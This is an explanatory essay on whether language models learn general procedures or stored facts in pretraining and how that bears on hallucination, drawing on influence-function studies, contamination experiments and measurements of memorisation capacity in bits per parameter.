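# What language models learn from web text, general procedures or stored facts, and why it matters for hallucination

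## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function, that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build them in stages. The first and longest, pretraining, fits the model to trillions of words, most of them from the web. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns general procedures that work on new inputs, particular facts, or both. The disagreement matters in practice because language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and the remedy depends on the cause. A bigger model or a search engine should fix false answers if they come only from missing facts, but more facts will not be enough if the answers also come from training that favours giving any answer over admitting ignorance.

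### How pretraining works

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it. In "The sky is blue", the target after "The" is "sky", and the target after "The sky" is "is". Nobody has to label the text, because each target is the next token in it.

The loss measures how badly a prediction went. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss at that position is −ln p. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who writes explainers, works out two cases: a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.605. Training tries to make the average over all N predictions as small as possible:

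L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

After each batch of text, an algorithm computes how much each parameter contributed to the loss and shifts it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that store everything the model has learned. The model has no separate table of facts. The loss doesn't measure whether a sentence is true, so false sentences in the training text affect the parameters in the same way as true ones.

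Most companies disclose little about these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model has 32 billion parameters and was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. Two shorter stages of 100 billion tokens each followed, one rich in code, mathematics and question answering and the other in long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a prompt that reads "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". A base model will probably continue it correctly, because many documents have that form, but its training has not consistently rewarded it for doing what a user wants.

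In post-training, developers show the base model good responses to imitate, then pairs of better and worse responses, and then let it attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed. This took about 9 days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, compared with 47 days for everything before it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the 5.93 trillion used in pretraining. Post-training can add some narrow knowledge, but a model almost certainly gets most of its knowledge of the world from pretraining.

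A language model with 32 billion parameters trained on 5.5 trillion tokens cannot have kept all of its training text. The text takes up 22 terabytes at four bytes a token, while the parameters take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly 340 times less.

### Facts, procedures and four test cases

A fact, as used here, is a single statement about a particular thing. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). A procedure is a method that gives answers for many inputs, such as how to compute the slope of a line. Memorisation and generalisation describe how a model holds the facts and procedures it learns. Memorisation is the information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what general patterns would predict, and researchers can measure it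 in bits. Generalisation is the information it holds about the process that produced the examples, which also applies to unseen examples. The two distinctions need not match, since a model could memorise a procedure's outputs without learning the procedure.

A person's birthday is an arbitrary fact. Nothing about their name predicts it, so a model can't work it out and must retain it from text that states it. A rough calculation of the loss shows why models learn such facts poorly. Suppose a date is a single token and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, a common size. A model that had learned nothing would spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary and have a loss of ln 128,000, about 11.8. A model that had learned only that dates follow "was born on" would spread its probability over 365 dates and have a loss of about 5.9. Learning that one pattern roughly halves the loss for every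 person in the training text, but removing the rest requires learning a separate date for each of them.

The regular plural is at the opposite extreme. Whoever has the rule can write "blickets" on first meeting a blicket. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the company's research for general readers, draws this contrast: spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow, while no pattern predicts a pet's birthday. (Even plurals have their arbitrary corner. A model has to learn "oxen" individually.)

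The capital of France is harder to classify. A model can't work it out from a general rule, because a rule such as "name the largest city" gets France right but Australia wrong. It must have encountered the fact in training. But the fact appears on the web so often, and in so many wordings, that the model doesn't just learn a copy of one sentence. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) gives this example of something that is both memorised, as a specific piece of information, and general, as something not tied to a particular phrasing.

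A person can work out 7 times 8 by repeated addition, but schoolchildren memorize the answer, and a model can do the same from the many multiplication tables on the web. The answer "56" looks the same in either case. Larger numbers make it a little easier to tell calculation from recall. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), an essay in the *New Yorker*, reported that GPT-3, a model from 2020, almost always added two-digit numbers correctly but managed only ten per cent with five digits. Hardly any web page contains "245 + 821", so GPT-3 was not recalling memorized sums. Its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the 1, so it had not learned the whole procedure either.

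Merullo and colleagues removed the components of a newer model's weights most involved in reciting training text. The model got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but its logical reasoning held up. They suggest that the model may have memorised the sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised components that the removal also damaged, but they don't choose between these explanations.

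The line between fact and procedure is clear for birthdays and plurals but blurred for cases in between. Models hardly ever get the capital of France wrong, so being a fact does not by itself make something hard to learn. Models struggle with facts that no pattern predicts and that the training text rarely mentions. Researchers call rarely mentioned facts long-tail facts.

### What counts as a hallucination

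OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that a language model generates. Some authors prefer "confabulation", since the model perceives nothing. In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a 600-billion-parameter model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

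Falsehoods of that kind contradict the world, while others contradict the prompt. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the prompt contained the word, which has one D. Researchers call errors that contradict the prompt intrinsic and the others extrinsic, but they disagree about what an extrinsic hallucination contradicts. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as contradicting the training data. In one of its examples, a model with a training cut-off in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. It does count a description of a Hong Kong bookstore that never existed.

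Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace such disputes to not stating which reference a claim is checked against. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. Someone who studies summarisation would mark that as a hallucination, while someone who tests general knowledge would mark it correct. Liu and colleagues want every test to specify the world it checks claims against and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

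For the question of what a model learns in pretraining, it is natural to judge answers against the actual world, so a hallucination is any plausible falsehood, including the outdated answer about Tokyo. Judging answers against the training data instead would have a limited effect. Kalai and colleagues point out that if the training text contained only truths, any falsehood about the world would also be unsupported by that text. The two definitions differ where the text is wrong or out of date.

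### Three questions that people run together

"Is it all just memorisation?" can mean at least three things.

The question can be about what a model's parameters store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) divides them into a share for factual associations, a share for procedural skills and a share for language itself. According to this account, more efficient training can shrink the shares for skills and language, but the share for facts can't be smaller than the information in those facts requires. The division is an assumption made so that an estimate is possible, and no one has found three separate parts inside a model.

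The question can be about what the model uses to produce a particular answer. It can draw on both its parameters and its prompt, and the prompt is far more accessible. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the 0.07 bits of weights that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has for each token it saw in training with the roughly 320 kilobytes of temporary memory it uses for each token in its prompt. Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described what the weights retain as "a hazy recollection", whereas the prompt is more like working memory. A model can therefore answer questions about a book well when a chapter is in the prompt and badly when it relies on its parameters alone.

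Or it can be a question about what causes false answers. People often take the storage question to settle this one, and it does not. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

The two models got nearly the same share right, so on this evidence they had about the same stock of usable facts, but one produced almost three times as many falsehoods. A model can also err when it is missing no facts, as in the DEEPSEEK miscount.

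### Who holds what

Petroni and colleagues took the idea of a store most literally, asking whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database of triples that engineers otherwise assemble with a chain of extraction software. They turned known facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences and checked whether the model ranked the right word first among some 21,000. Their best model, BERT-large, has 340 million parameters and was given no extra training. It was right 74.5 per cent of the time on relations that pair one thing with one other, such as capital-of, and 24.3 per cent of the time on relations that link many things to many others. On birth dates it was right 1.4 per cent of the time, a little below the 1.9 per cent it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Petroni and colleagues warned that even the correct answers might reflect which words tend to occur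 together rather than any understanding of the sentences.

Chiang compares ChatGPT to a copy that has lost detail. His essay starts from a Xerox photocopier that saved space by storing similar-looking patches of an image once and reusing them. When it copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, it labelled all three 14.13. The wrong figures were crisp, so they didn't alert anyone as blurred ones would have. Chiang calls ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web" and treats its hallucinations as readable compression artefacts.

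The analogy captures the fluency of false answers well. It is a worse fit for a model that declines half the questions it is asked, because a photocopier can't leave uncertain labels blank. Chiang also proposed a test, under which the analogy would no longer apply if models began to write text good enough to train new models on. Olmo 3's post-training data includes synthetic reasoning examples, so the analogy no longer seems to apply to reasoning, though it has held up better for facts.

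The argument for procedures also starts from compression, and Chiang presents it fairly. The best way to shrink a file of a million worked sums is to discover arithmetic and store a calculator, which can then also handle sums that were never in the file. If pretraining amounts to compression, it should favour procedures wherever the text has them. Karpathy comes closest to the view that procedures are what matter. He told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things: the network picks up knowledge, and it becomes intelligent by absorbing the algorithmic patterns in text. He said "You don't need or want the knowledge", and he would like to strip much of it out and keep a "cognitive core". *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a related experiment in which models train on the output of simple algorithms before any language.

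But compression does not favour a procedure for birthdays, because no procedure generates them and the shortest description of a list of random dates is more or less the list itself. The compression argument therefore implies that models learn procedures where the text has patterns, store items where it does not, and have gaps where they lack space or the text repeats an item too rarely. Merullo and colleagues hold a position close to this. They take it as settled that models both recite and generalise, and ask how the two share the same weights. Raschka likewise holds that the two are not cleanly separable, since one sentence can join a memorised fragment to a general pattern.

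### The argument to test

From these materials one can build an explanation of hallucination:

1. Pretraining captures general patterns well and many particular facts poorly.
2. A question about a missing fact still calls up the pattern of an answer.
3. Nothing reliably stops that answer from being given.

The model therefore hallucinates when asked a question whose answer it lacks. This conclusion does not cover miscounting letters or repeating falsehoods learned from false text.

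The BERT results behind the claim about patterns and facts are old and come from a small model, but recent results also support it. Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, scores 96.2 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 30.9 per cent on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Its predecessor of the same size scored 49.2 and 37.2, so scores rose sharply on mathematics and fell on factual recall. Post-training accounts for part of the rise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from one family. The smaller beat the previous best open model on code and mathematics but scored far below the larger on knowledge, which the paper attributes to the larger model's higher parameter count. A model of fixed size that recalled rare facts as well as common ones would count against the claim,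 as would evidence that apparent procedures are collections of memorised cases. A subtler threat to the claim is that the weights may contain the facts but the model fails to recall them.

The claim about the pattern of an answer has some direct support. Petroni and colleagues found that when BERT-large was wrong, it generally still named the right type of thing. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, its top candidates were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, all Italian cities. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays were all well-formed dates. The claim would be weakened if models mostly answered questions about missing facts with the wrong type of thing, or if base models tended by default to continue such questions with "unknown". It would also be weakened if most false answers repeated false statements in the training text, because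 then the pattern would not be filling in for a missing fact.

The remaining claim is that nothing reliably stops a model from answering when it lacks the answer. The word "reliably" matters because models do sometimes decline. In the SimpleQA comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined two thirds of the questions it did not get right, while o4-mini declined about one in seventy-six. A model that declined nearly every question whose answer it lacked, and still answered the ones it could, would refute the claim. It would have to do both because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors.

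## Tracing answers back to the training documents

A correct answer to (7 − 4) × 7 does not show whether a model calculated it or recalled the steps from the web. Researchers would normally test the model on questions kept out of the training set, but it is very hard to know what a set with trillions of tokens of web text contains. They can instead trace an answer back to the training documents that made the model likely to produce it. If the model recalled the answer, those documents should contain it. If the model applied a procedure, they should explain or demonstrate that procedure, and the same documents should turn up for every question that requires it.

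Ruis, Mozes and colleagues carried out this search in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). The documents suggested that language models reason by drawing on general procedures learned in pretraining. This surprised Laura Ruis, the lead author, who had expected to find recall. A common view at the time was that a model "reasons" by looking up each intermediate step in its parameters and combining them.

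### How an influence function works

The direct way to learn what a document contributed is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models, but doing this for millions of documents is impractical. An influence function estimates the difference without retraining. The idea comes from statistics, where Frank Hampel used it in 1974 to describe how much a single observation changes an estimate.

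Write θ for the model's parameters, ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on one document z, and J(θ) for the average loss over the whole training set. Suppose training has reached the parameters θ* at which J is lowest. There the gradient of J, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero. Now give document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ) instead. The minimum shifts to a point where

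∇J(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the rate at which the parameters move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. What matters here is the effect of that movement on a particular answer y to a particular prompt x, so the last step is to multiply by the gradient of the answer's log-probability:

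influence of z on y = −∇ln p(y | x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

In a training set of N documents, adding another copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N. The same calculation therefore covers both cases, with the sign reversed.

Training on document z pushes the parameters along −∇ℓ, and moving them along ∇ln p makes the answer more likely. If the two directions agree, the document has a positive influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, and a document pushes each by 2 in a direction that raises the answer's log-probability at a rate of 1. Multiplying the gradients gives an influence of 4. If the curvature is 1 for the first parameter and 100 for the second, because many other documents depend on the second, the influence is instead 2/1 + 2/100, or 2.02. Nearly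 all of it comes from the first parameter, which the other documents constrain less.

The Hessian is also why the method takes so much computation. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has about 49 billion billion entries. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which Roger Grosse and colleagues had adapted to large language models in 2023. It covers only the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, and ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals vary independently of the error signals passed back during training. This splits the layer's matrix into two smaller ones that a computer can invert separately. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the two matrices have 285 million entries in total, compared with 4.5 million billion in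 the original. A correction then re-estimates the curvature along each direction given by the smaller matrices.

Ranking all the pretraining documents for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself. The researchers therefore took a sample of documents, compressed the gradients of all their questions to fit in memory, and went through the sample once.

They also checked whether the estimates predict what happens when data is deleted. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed 2,000 of them and trained it again. Its accuracy was 57 per cent when the removed examples were chosen at random, but 38 per cent when they were the ones with the highest influence scores. This is good evidence that the method works on small fine-tuning sets. The study applies the method to pretraining data, but repeating the check there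 would have taken too much compute.

### The experiment

The two models, from Cohere's Command R series, have 7 and 35 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. Each answered 40 factual questions, 40 reasoning questions and 20 control questions. The researchers then scored 5 million passages, drawn evenly from the whole course of pretraining, for their influence on every answer. Each passage had 512 tokens, for a total of about 2.5 billion. A sample of that size would be about 0.05 per cent of the text in Olmo 3's first training stage.

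The reasoning questions were simple. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic on numbers up to 20, the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. Ruis and colleagues chose only tasks on which a model got at least 80 per cent right, and they had the models write out their steps. For the factual set, they picked 20 questions that each model got right and 20 that it got wrong. When asked for the smallest member of the camel family, the larger model answered "dromedary" instead of "vicuña". Like BERT's Italian cities, this answer was false but of the right type.

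A long answer has more tokens for a document to influence than a short one. To make scores comparable across answers, the researchers divided each score by the answer's information content, −ln p, which equals the loss summed over the answer's tokens.

The control questions resemble the real ones but have the answer in the prompt. One states that the slope of a line is −22 and then asks for the slope. Another describes Wirtu, a 29,029-foot mountain on the planet Zog, and asks for the name and height of the planet's tallest mountain. If these questions produced the same rankings as the real ones, the rankings would reflect wording and layout rather than recall or reasoning.

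### What the influential documents contained

For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer. The researchers searched the 500 most influential passages for each question, the top 0.01 per cent of the sample. Among the 20 factual questions that each model answered correctly, they found the answer for 55 per cent with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. The two figures are not comparable, because the larger model's questions were more obscure ("In which year did the Beinecke Library open?") and only 16 of the 40 appeared in both sets.

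Some of the sources are easy to recognise. When the smaller model gave the height of Mount Everest, the most influential passage was a list of trivia questions that included the height, and the passages ranked fourth, sixth and seventh also contained it. One passage that contained the height was a Portuguese news item about a 19-year-old American climber. When the larger model was asked what a housefly larva is called, a pest-control company's page on houseflies ranked sixth.

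For reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues counted an answer as found even if its steps were spread over several passages. They found answers to two of the questions the smaller model had got right, or 7.4 per cent, and to none for the larger model. However, passages with instructions for calculating a slope, in code or in equations, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One passage was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line through two points, and another was a multiple-choice exercise with the formula as the correct option.

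The rankings also overlapped as they would if the model were using a shared procedure. For every pair of questions, the researchers correlated the influence scores of all 5 million passages. In the smaller model, the correlation averaged 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual questions. Passages that helped with one slope question therefore tended to help with others, but those that helped with the Everest question were of little use for the housefly question. Per unit of information in the answer, individual passages also had less influence on reasoning than on factual recall, and the total influence varied less from one reasoning question to another. Factual answers depended more on whether the sample happened to include the right page.

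Code and technical forums supplied far more of the influential passages for reasoning than their share of the training data would predict. Passages from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange were 50 times as common in the top 50 as in a random draw for the smaller model, and 62 times for the larger. The same sources were also over-represented among the passages that most *reduced* the probability of the models' answers, and among the influential passages for the reasoning controls, which need no calculation. Code clearly has a large effect on text of this kind, but these rankings don't establish that it teaches models to reason, or that adding more of it would make them reason better.

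### How far the result reaches

The most obvious objection is that the models recalled the answers from pages too rare to appear in the sample of 5 million passages. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the influential passages they did find were plainly relevant and it would be odd for a model to depend on very rare pages for small subtractions and multiplications. They also searched part of the sample for answers outside the top 500 passages. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found a passage with the answer to one of the steps. For example, a programmer's list of sums that included 4 + 5 = 9 ranked only 2,140th for a question that needed that sum.

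This reply is stronger for arithmetic than for the other tasks, since the search found only three such steps for slopes and equations. Some passages with step answers also ranked highly. With the smaller model, 9 of the 43 found were in the top 0.02 per cent, compared with 35 of 73 passages containing factual answers. With the larger model, 4 of 7 were, compared with 15 of 17. These counts are small, and the shares are all inflated because the search was more thorough near the top of the rankings. Some of the passages also seem to rank highly for reasons other than the step answers they contain. For example, a practice sheet on the order of operations contains the step 5 − 3 = 2, but it was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, most of which don't use that step. Overall, the evidence favours procedures for arithmetic, though it doesn't rule out some recall of individual sums.

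Layout explains part of the correlations. Two slope questions whose written-out solutions differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while two with differently formatted solutions had a correlation of 0.55. Control questions help to separate the effect of layout from other effects. With the larger model, no slope question had a correlation above 0.30 with any question of another kind, but 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions did. For linear equations, only 34 of 190 pairs exceeded the highest correlation with a control. The researchers accept that superficial similarity mainly explains the correlations for equations. They also had to restrict those questions to positive answers and the letter x before the model could reach 80 per cent accuracy.

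Relative to the top passage, influence fell off slightly faster down the ranking for reasoning than for facts. Among the questions the larger model got right, influence declined as rank to the power −0.36 for reasoning and −0.32 for facts, so the 500th passage has about 11 per cent of the influence of the first for reasoning and about 14 per cent for facts. The difference is small but statistically significant. The opposite might be expected if a model relied on a few pages to recall a fact and drew a little from many pages to reason. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to encounter a fact on many pages before it memorises it, which would spread the influence out. They also allow that the difference could be noise. For the slope question with the steepest decline, the top passage was a timetable of a lunar eclipse in 1946.

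The two models had the same training data and 36 questions in common, yet their influence scores for the same question had an average correlation of just 0.02. The correlation was only 0.19 even for the question about the capital of Belgium, which both models answered in the same words. Ruis and colleagues connect the low correlations with earlier evidence that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. They could also mean that each ranking contains a lot of noise. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the passages on slopes rank high for both models, but it is a reason to trust the broad pattern more than any single passage's rank.

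The method also holds fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another, so it may miss certain kinds of reasoning that some research locates there. Merullo and colleagues used a different method, which changes the weights directly, and found that arithmetic got worse along with recitation.

The procedures may not be very general. These tasks are school exercises, and Ruis and colleagues found no sign that passages useful for calculating slopes were also useful for solving linear equations, although both are elementary algebra. The models seem to have learned a collection of separate methods, which is more general than a list of answers but much less general than the all-purpose "cognitive core" that Karpathy would like to extract.

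Later work has found some transfer at a different stage of training. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to post-training examples. Hard mathematics problems improved both mathematics and code, while easy coding tasks were the most useful for code. Adjusting the training mix accordingly raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10 to 20 per cent, or from three to six of the 30 problems. Coding accuracy rose from 33.8 to 35.3 per cent.

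### Common problems and leaked tests

Older research points towards memory. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues counted how often numbers appeared in the training text of several open models and tested the models on arithmetic with those numbers. In some cases accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least frequent tenth. A model that had learned a general procedure for multiplication would not need to see 23 as often as 24 to multiply both equally well.

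*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar in GPT-4. The model decoded the same simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. In a follow-up, the same researchers found that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, performed much better but was still somewhat sensitive to how probable the text was.

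These results come from older, weaker models, and they don't show that the models had only memorised answers. GPT-4 is very unlikely to have memorised the decoding of half the test messages. More likely, it had learned an unreliable version of the procedure and defaulted to common sentences where the procedure failed. This improves accuracy when the right answer is a common sentence and reduces it otherwise. A bias towards likely text could also explain why a model gives a false but well-formed birthday.

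The frequency studies contradict the influence study less sharply than they might appear to. Ruis and colleagues chose tasks that their models could already do fairly reliably, while the frequency studies looked for where performance breaks down. The same model can have a working method for finding slopes with small whole numbers and a poor one for unusual multiplications. Ruis and colleagues don't claim that reasoning in language models is robust, or that leaked test questions don't matter.

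Leaked test questions, which researchers call contamination, are a practical worry because they would let a model score well by remembering the answers. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) contaminated two models on purpose. Their test asks for step-by-step instructions for everyday goals, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker, and draws its questions from web pages. The researchers trained the base versions of Olmo 3 on another 10 billion tokens, in which those pages appeared between zero and ten times. The score is the percentage of answers without a critical failure, as judged by a smaller model that agrees with human annotators about 80 per cent of the time.

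| Times the model saw the source page | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model: perplexity on the page | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 7B model: test score | 14.0 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| 32B model: perplexity on the page | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 32B model: test score | 33.3 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 38.1 | 37.9 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 8.0 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about one in eight, and a perplexity of 1.2 means about 83 per cent. After ten exposures, the larger model could therefore come close to reciting the pages. Yet its score was only 4.6 points higher than with no exposure, and almost all of that gain came from the first exposure, so later repetitions helped the model predict the text but barely improved its instructions.

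This is good evidence that memorising a page is different from being able to write usable instructions. It is weaker evidence for procedures in the sense used here. A recipe for glazed nuts serves only one goal, unlike the slope formula, which works for any two points. Such instructions also often contain arbitrary facts. For example, one test item is about selling a share of an apartment, and a model can't use a general skill to work out that the seller must give the co-owners 30 days to respond. A model may also have memorised a page and still fail to use it when the question comes in another form.

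### Answers that no document contained

New mathematics removes the need to search the training data, because a model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which Anthropic published in October, is a clear case. 3-SAT asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Checking all the assignments takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) explains for general readers in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, held that the worst-case time is exponential in n. Anthropic's model Claude found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis, and the result has a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean.

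The literature could not have contained this answer, and much of it was based on the opposite assumption, so pure retrieval cannot explain what the whole system can do. Retrieval may still have provided many of the parts. The paper cites 92 earlier works, and a mathematician would also have relied on the literature.

An earlier result shows more clearly how such parts are combined. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a result by Claude related to the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros of the zeta function that determine the primes all lie on one line. Claude had raised the proportion of them known to lie there from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. Its new step was a way to combine known results from recent papers by several number theorists and a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Claude's first 650 ideas had all failed. A member of staff then told it to try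 again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work.

We can learn less about pretraining from these proofs than about AI. The 3-SAT algorithm took 14 million tokens of output, about the length of a hundred novels, with no human input. A long search can produce a result even when the chance of a good idea is modest, provided the model can recognise and discard failures. Post-training also matters because it rewards models for solving problems.

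There is some evidence on how much each training stage contributes, though it comes from instruction following rather than mathematics. Chang and colleagues gave the same post-training to versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from different points in its pretraining. The reinforcement learning part of post-training, which rewards successful attempts, added 3.6 points to the test score of a version that had completed a tenth of pretraining and 20.3 points to that of the fully pretrained version.

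## How much information a model can store

Influence scores show which pages a model drew on for an answer, but not how much of those pages it stored. Knowing the limit on a model's storage would settle part of the dispute about memorisation, because a model can't recall text that its parameters have no room for. To measure that limit, researchers first need to distinguish text that a model has stored from text that it can work out.

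### Subtracting what a model could work out

Researchers often count a passage as memorised if they can get the model to reproduce it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that reproducing a passage does not prove the model memorised it. They give the example of asking a model for 2 to the power 100, which is 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that outputs all 31 digits may have stored them from a web page, or it may have started with 2 and doubled it 99 times.

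Their definition measures information in bits. A compression program that uses a model's predictions can encode a string of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions give shorter codes. (This is the training loss again, in base 2 and summed over the string.) Write θ̂ for the trained model and θ for a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of how such text comes about. The unintended memorisation of a string x is

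mem(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe x to someone who already has the reference model. The second is the number needed for someone who has both models. Strictly, H is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, which nobody can compute in general. Morris and colleagues therefore estimate it from code lengths, and for the second term they use whichever model gives the shorter code:

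mem(x) ≈ max(0, log₂ p(x | θ̂) − log₂ p(x | θ))

Suppose the reference model can do the arithmetic and gives the right value of 2 to the power 100 a probability of 0.5, while the trained model gives it 0.99. The unintended memorisation is about 1 bit. Now suppose a web page contains a random serial number of 31 digits. The reference model can only guess each digit, so encoding the number with it takes 103 bits. If the trained model gives the number a probability of 0.99, it has memorised nearly all 103 bits.

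Any information the trained model contains about a string that is not unintended memorisation counts as generalisation, so the split between the two depends on the choice of reference model. If a large reference model can complete "The capital of France is", a smaller model's ability to do so counts as generalisation, even though no general procedure produces "Paris". Unintended memorisation therefore leaves out some of the facts a model has stored, and a model with a low figure for it may still have learned many facts.

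### Random strings

Random data has no patterns to learn, so everything a model learns about it is memorisation. Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total number of memorised bits rose to a ceiling and stayed there. The ceiling grew in proportion to the model's size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

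The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter in half precision, which uses 16 bits for each parameter, and 3.83 in full precision, which uses 32. Doubling the space for each parameter therefore raised capacity by only 9 per cent.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters. They measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slowly. All such figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might fit more into the same model. As a check, they scored 1,024 strings that the model had not seen and found less than a quarter of a bit memorised in each.

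The model had first learned English from Wikipedia, which made random strings harder to encode. Before it was trained on any, it needed an average of 1,165 bits per string, compared with 704 if it had assigned every possible string equal probability.

### Facts in sentences

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and wrote their biographies from sentence templates. Storing a random pronoun takes 1 bit, and storing one of 67,200 birth dates takes 16. A birth city, university, subject and employer take between 6.6 and 8.2 bits each. The city where the person works adds no bits, because the employer determines it. The total is 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name.

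Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the information in the names and these details, not in the rest of each sentence. Their models, which had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, stored at least 2 bits per parameter at their peak when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. Different model designs gave much the same result. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits after training made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The models could also use most of these facts to answer questions, an ability not tested in experiments with random strings.

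One reason for the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter is that a model trained on biographies also uses capacity to learn English sentences, which the lower figure doesn't include. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single fixed biography instead of many rewordings, their figure fell slightly, which they attribute to models using capacity to store the exact wording.

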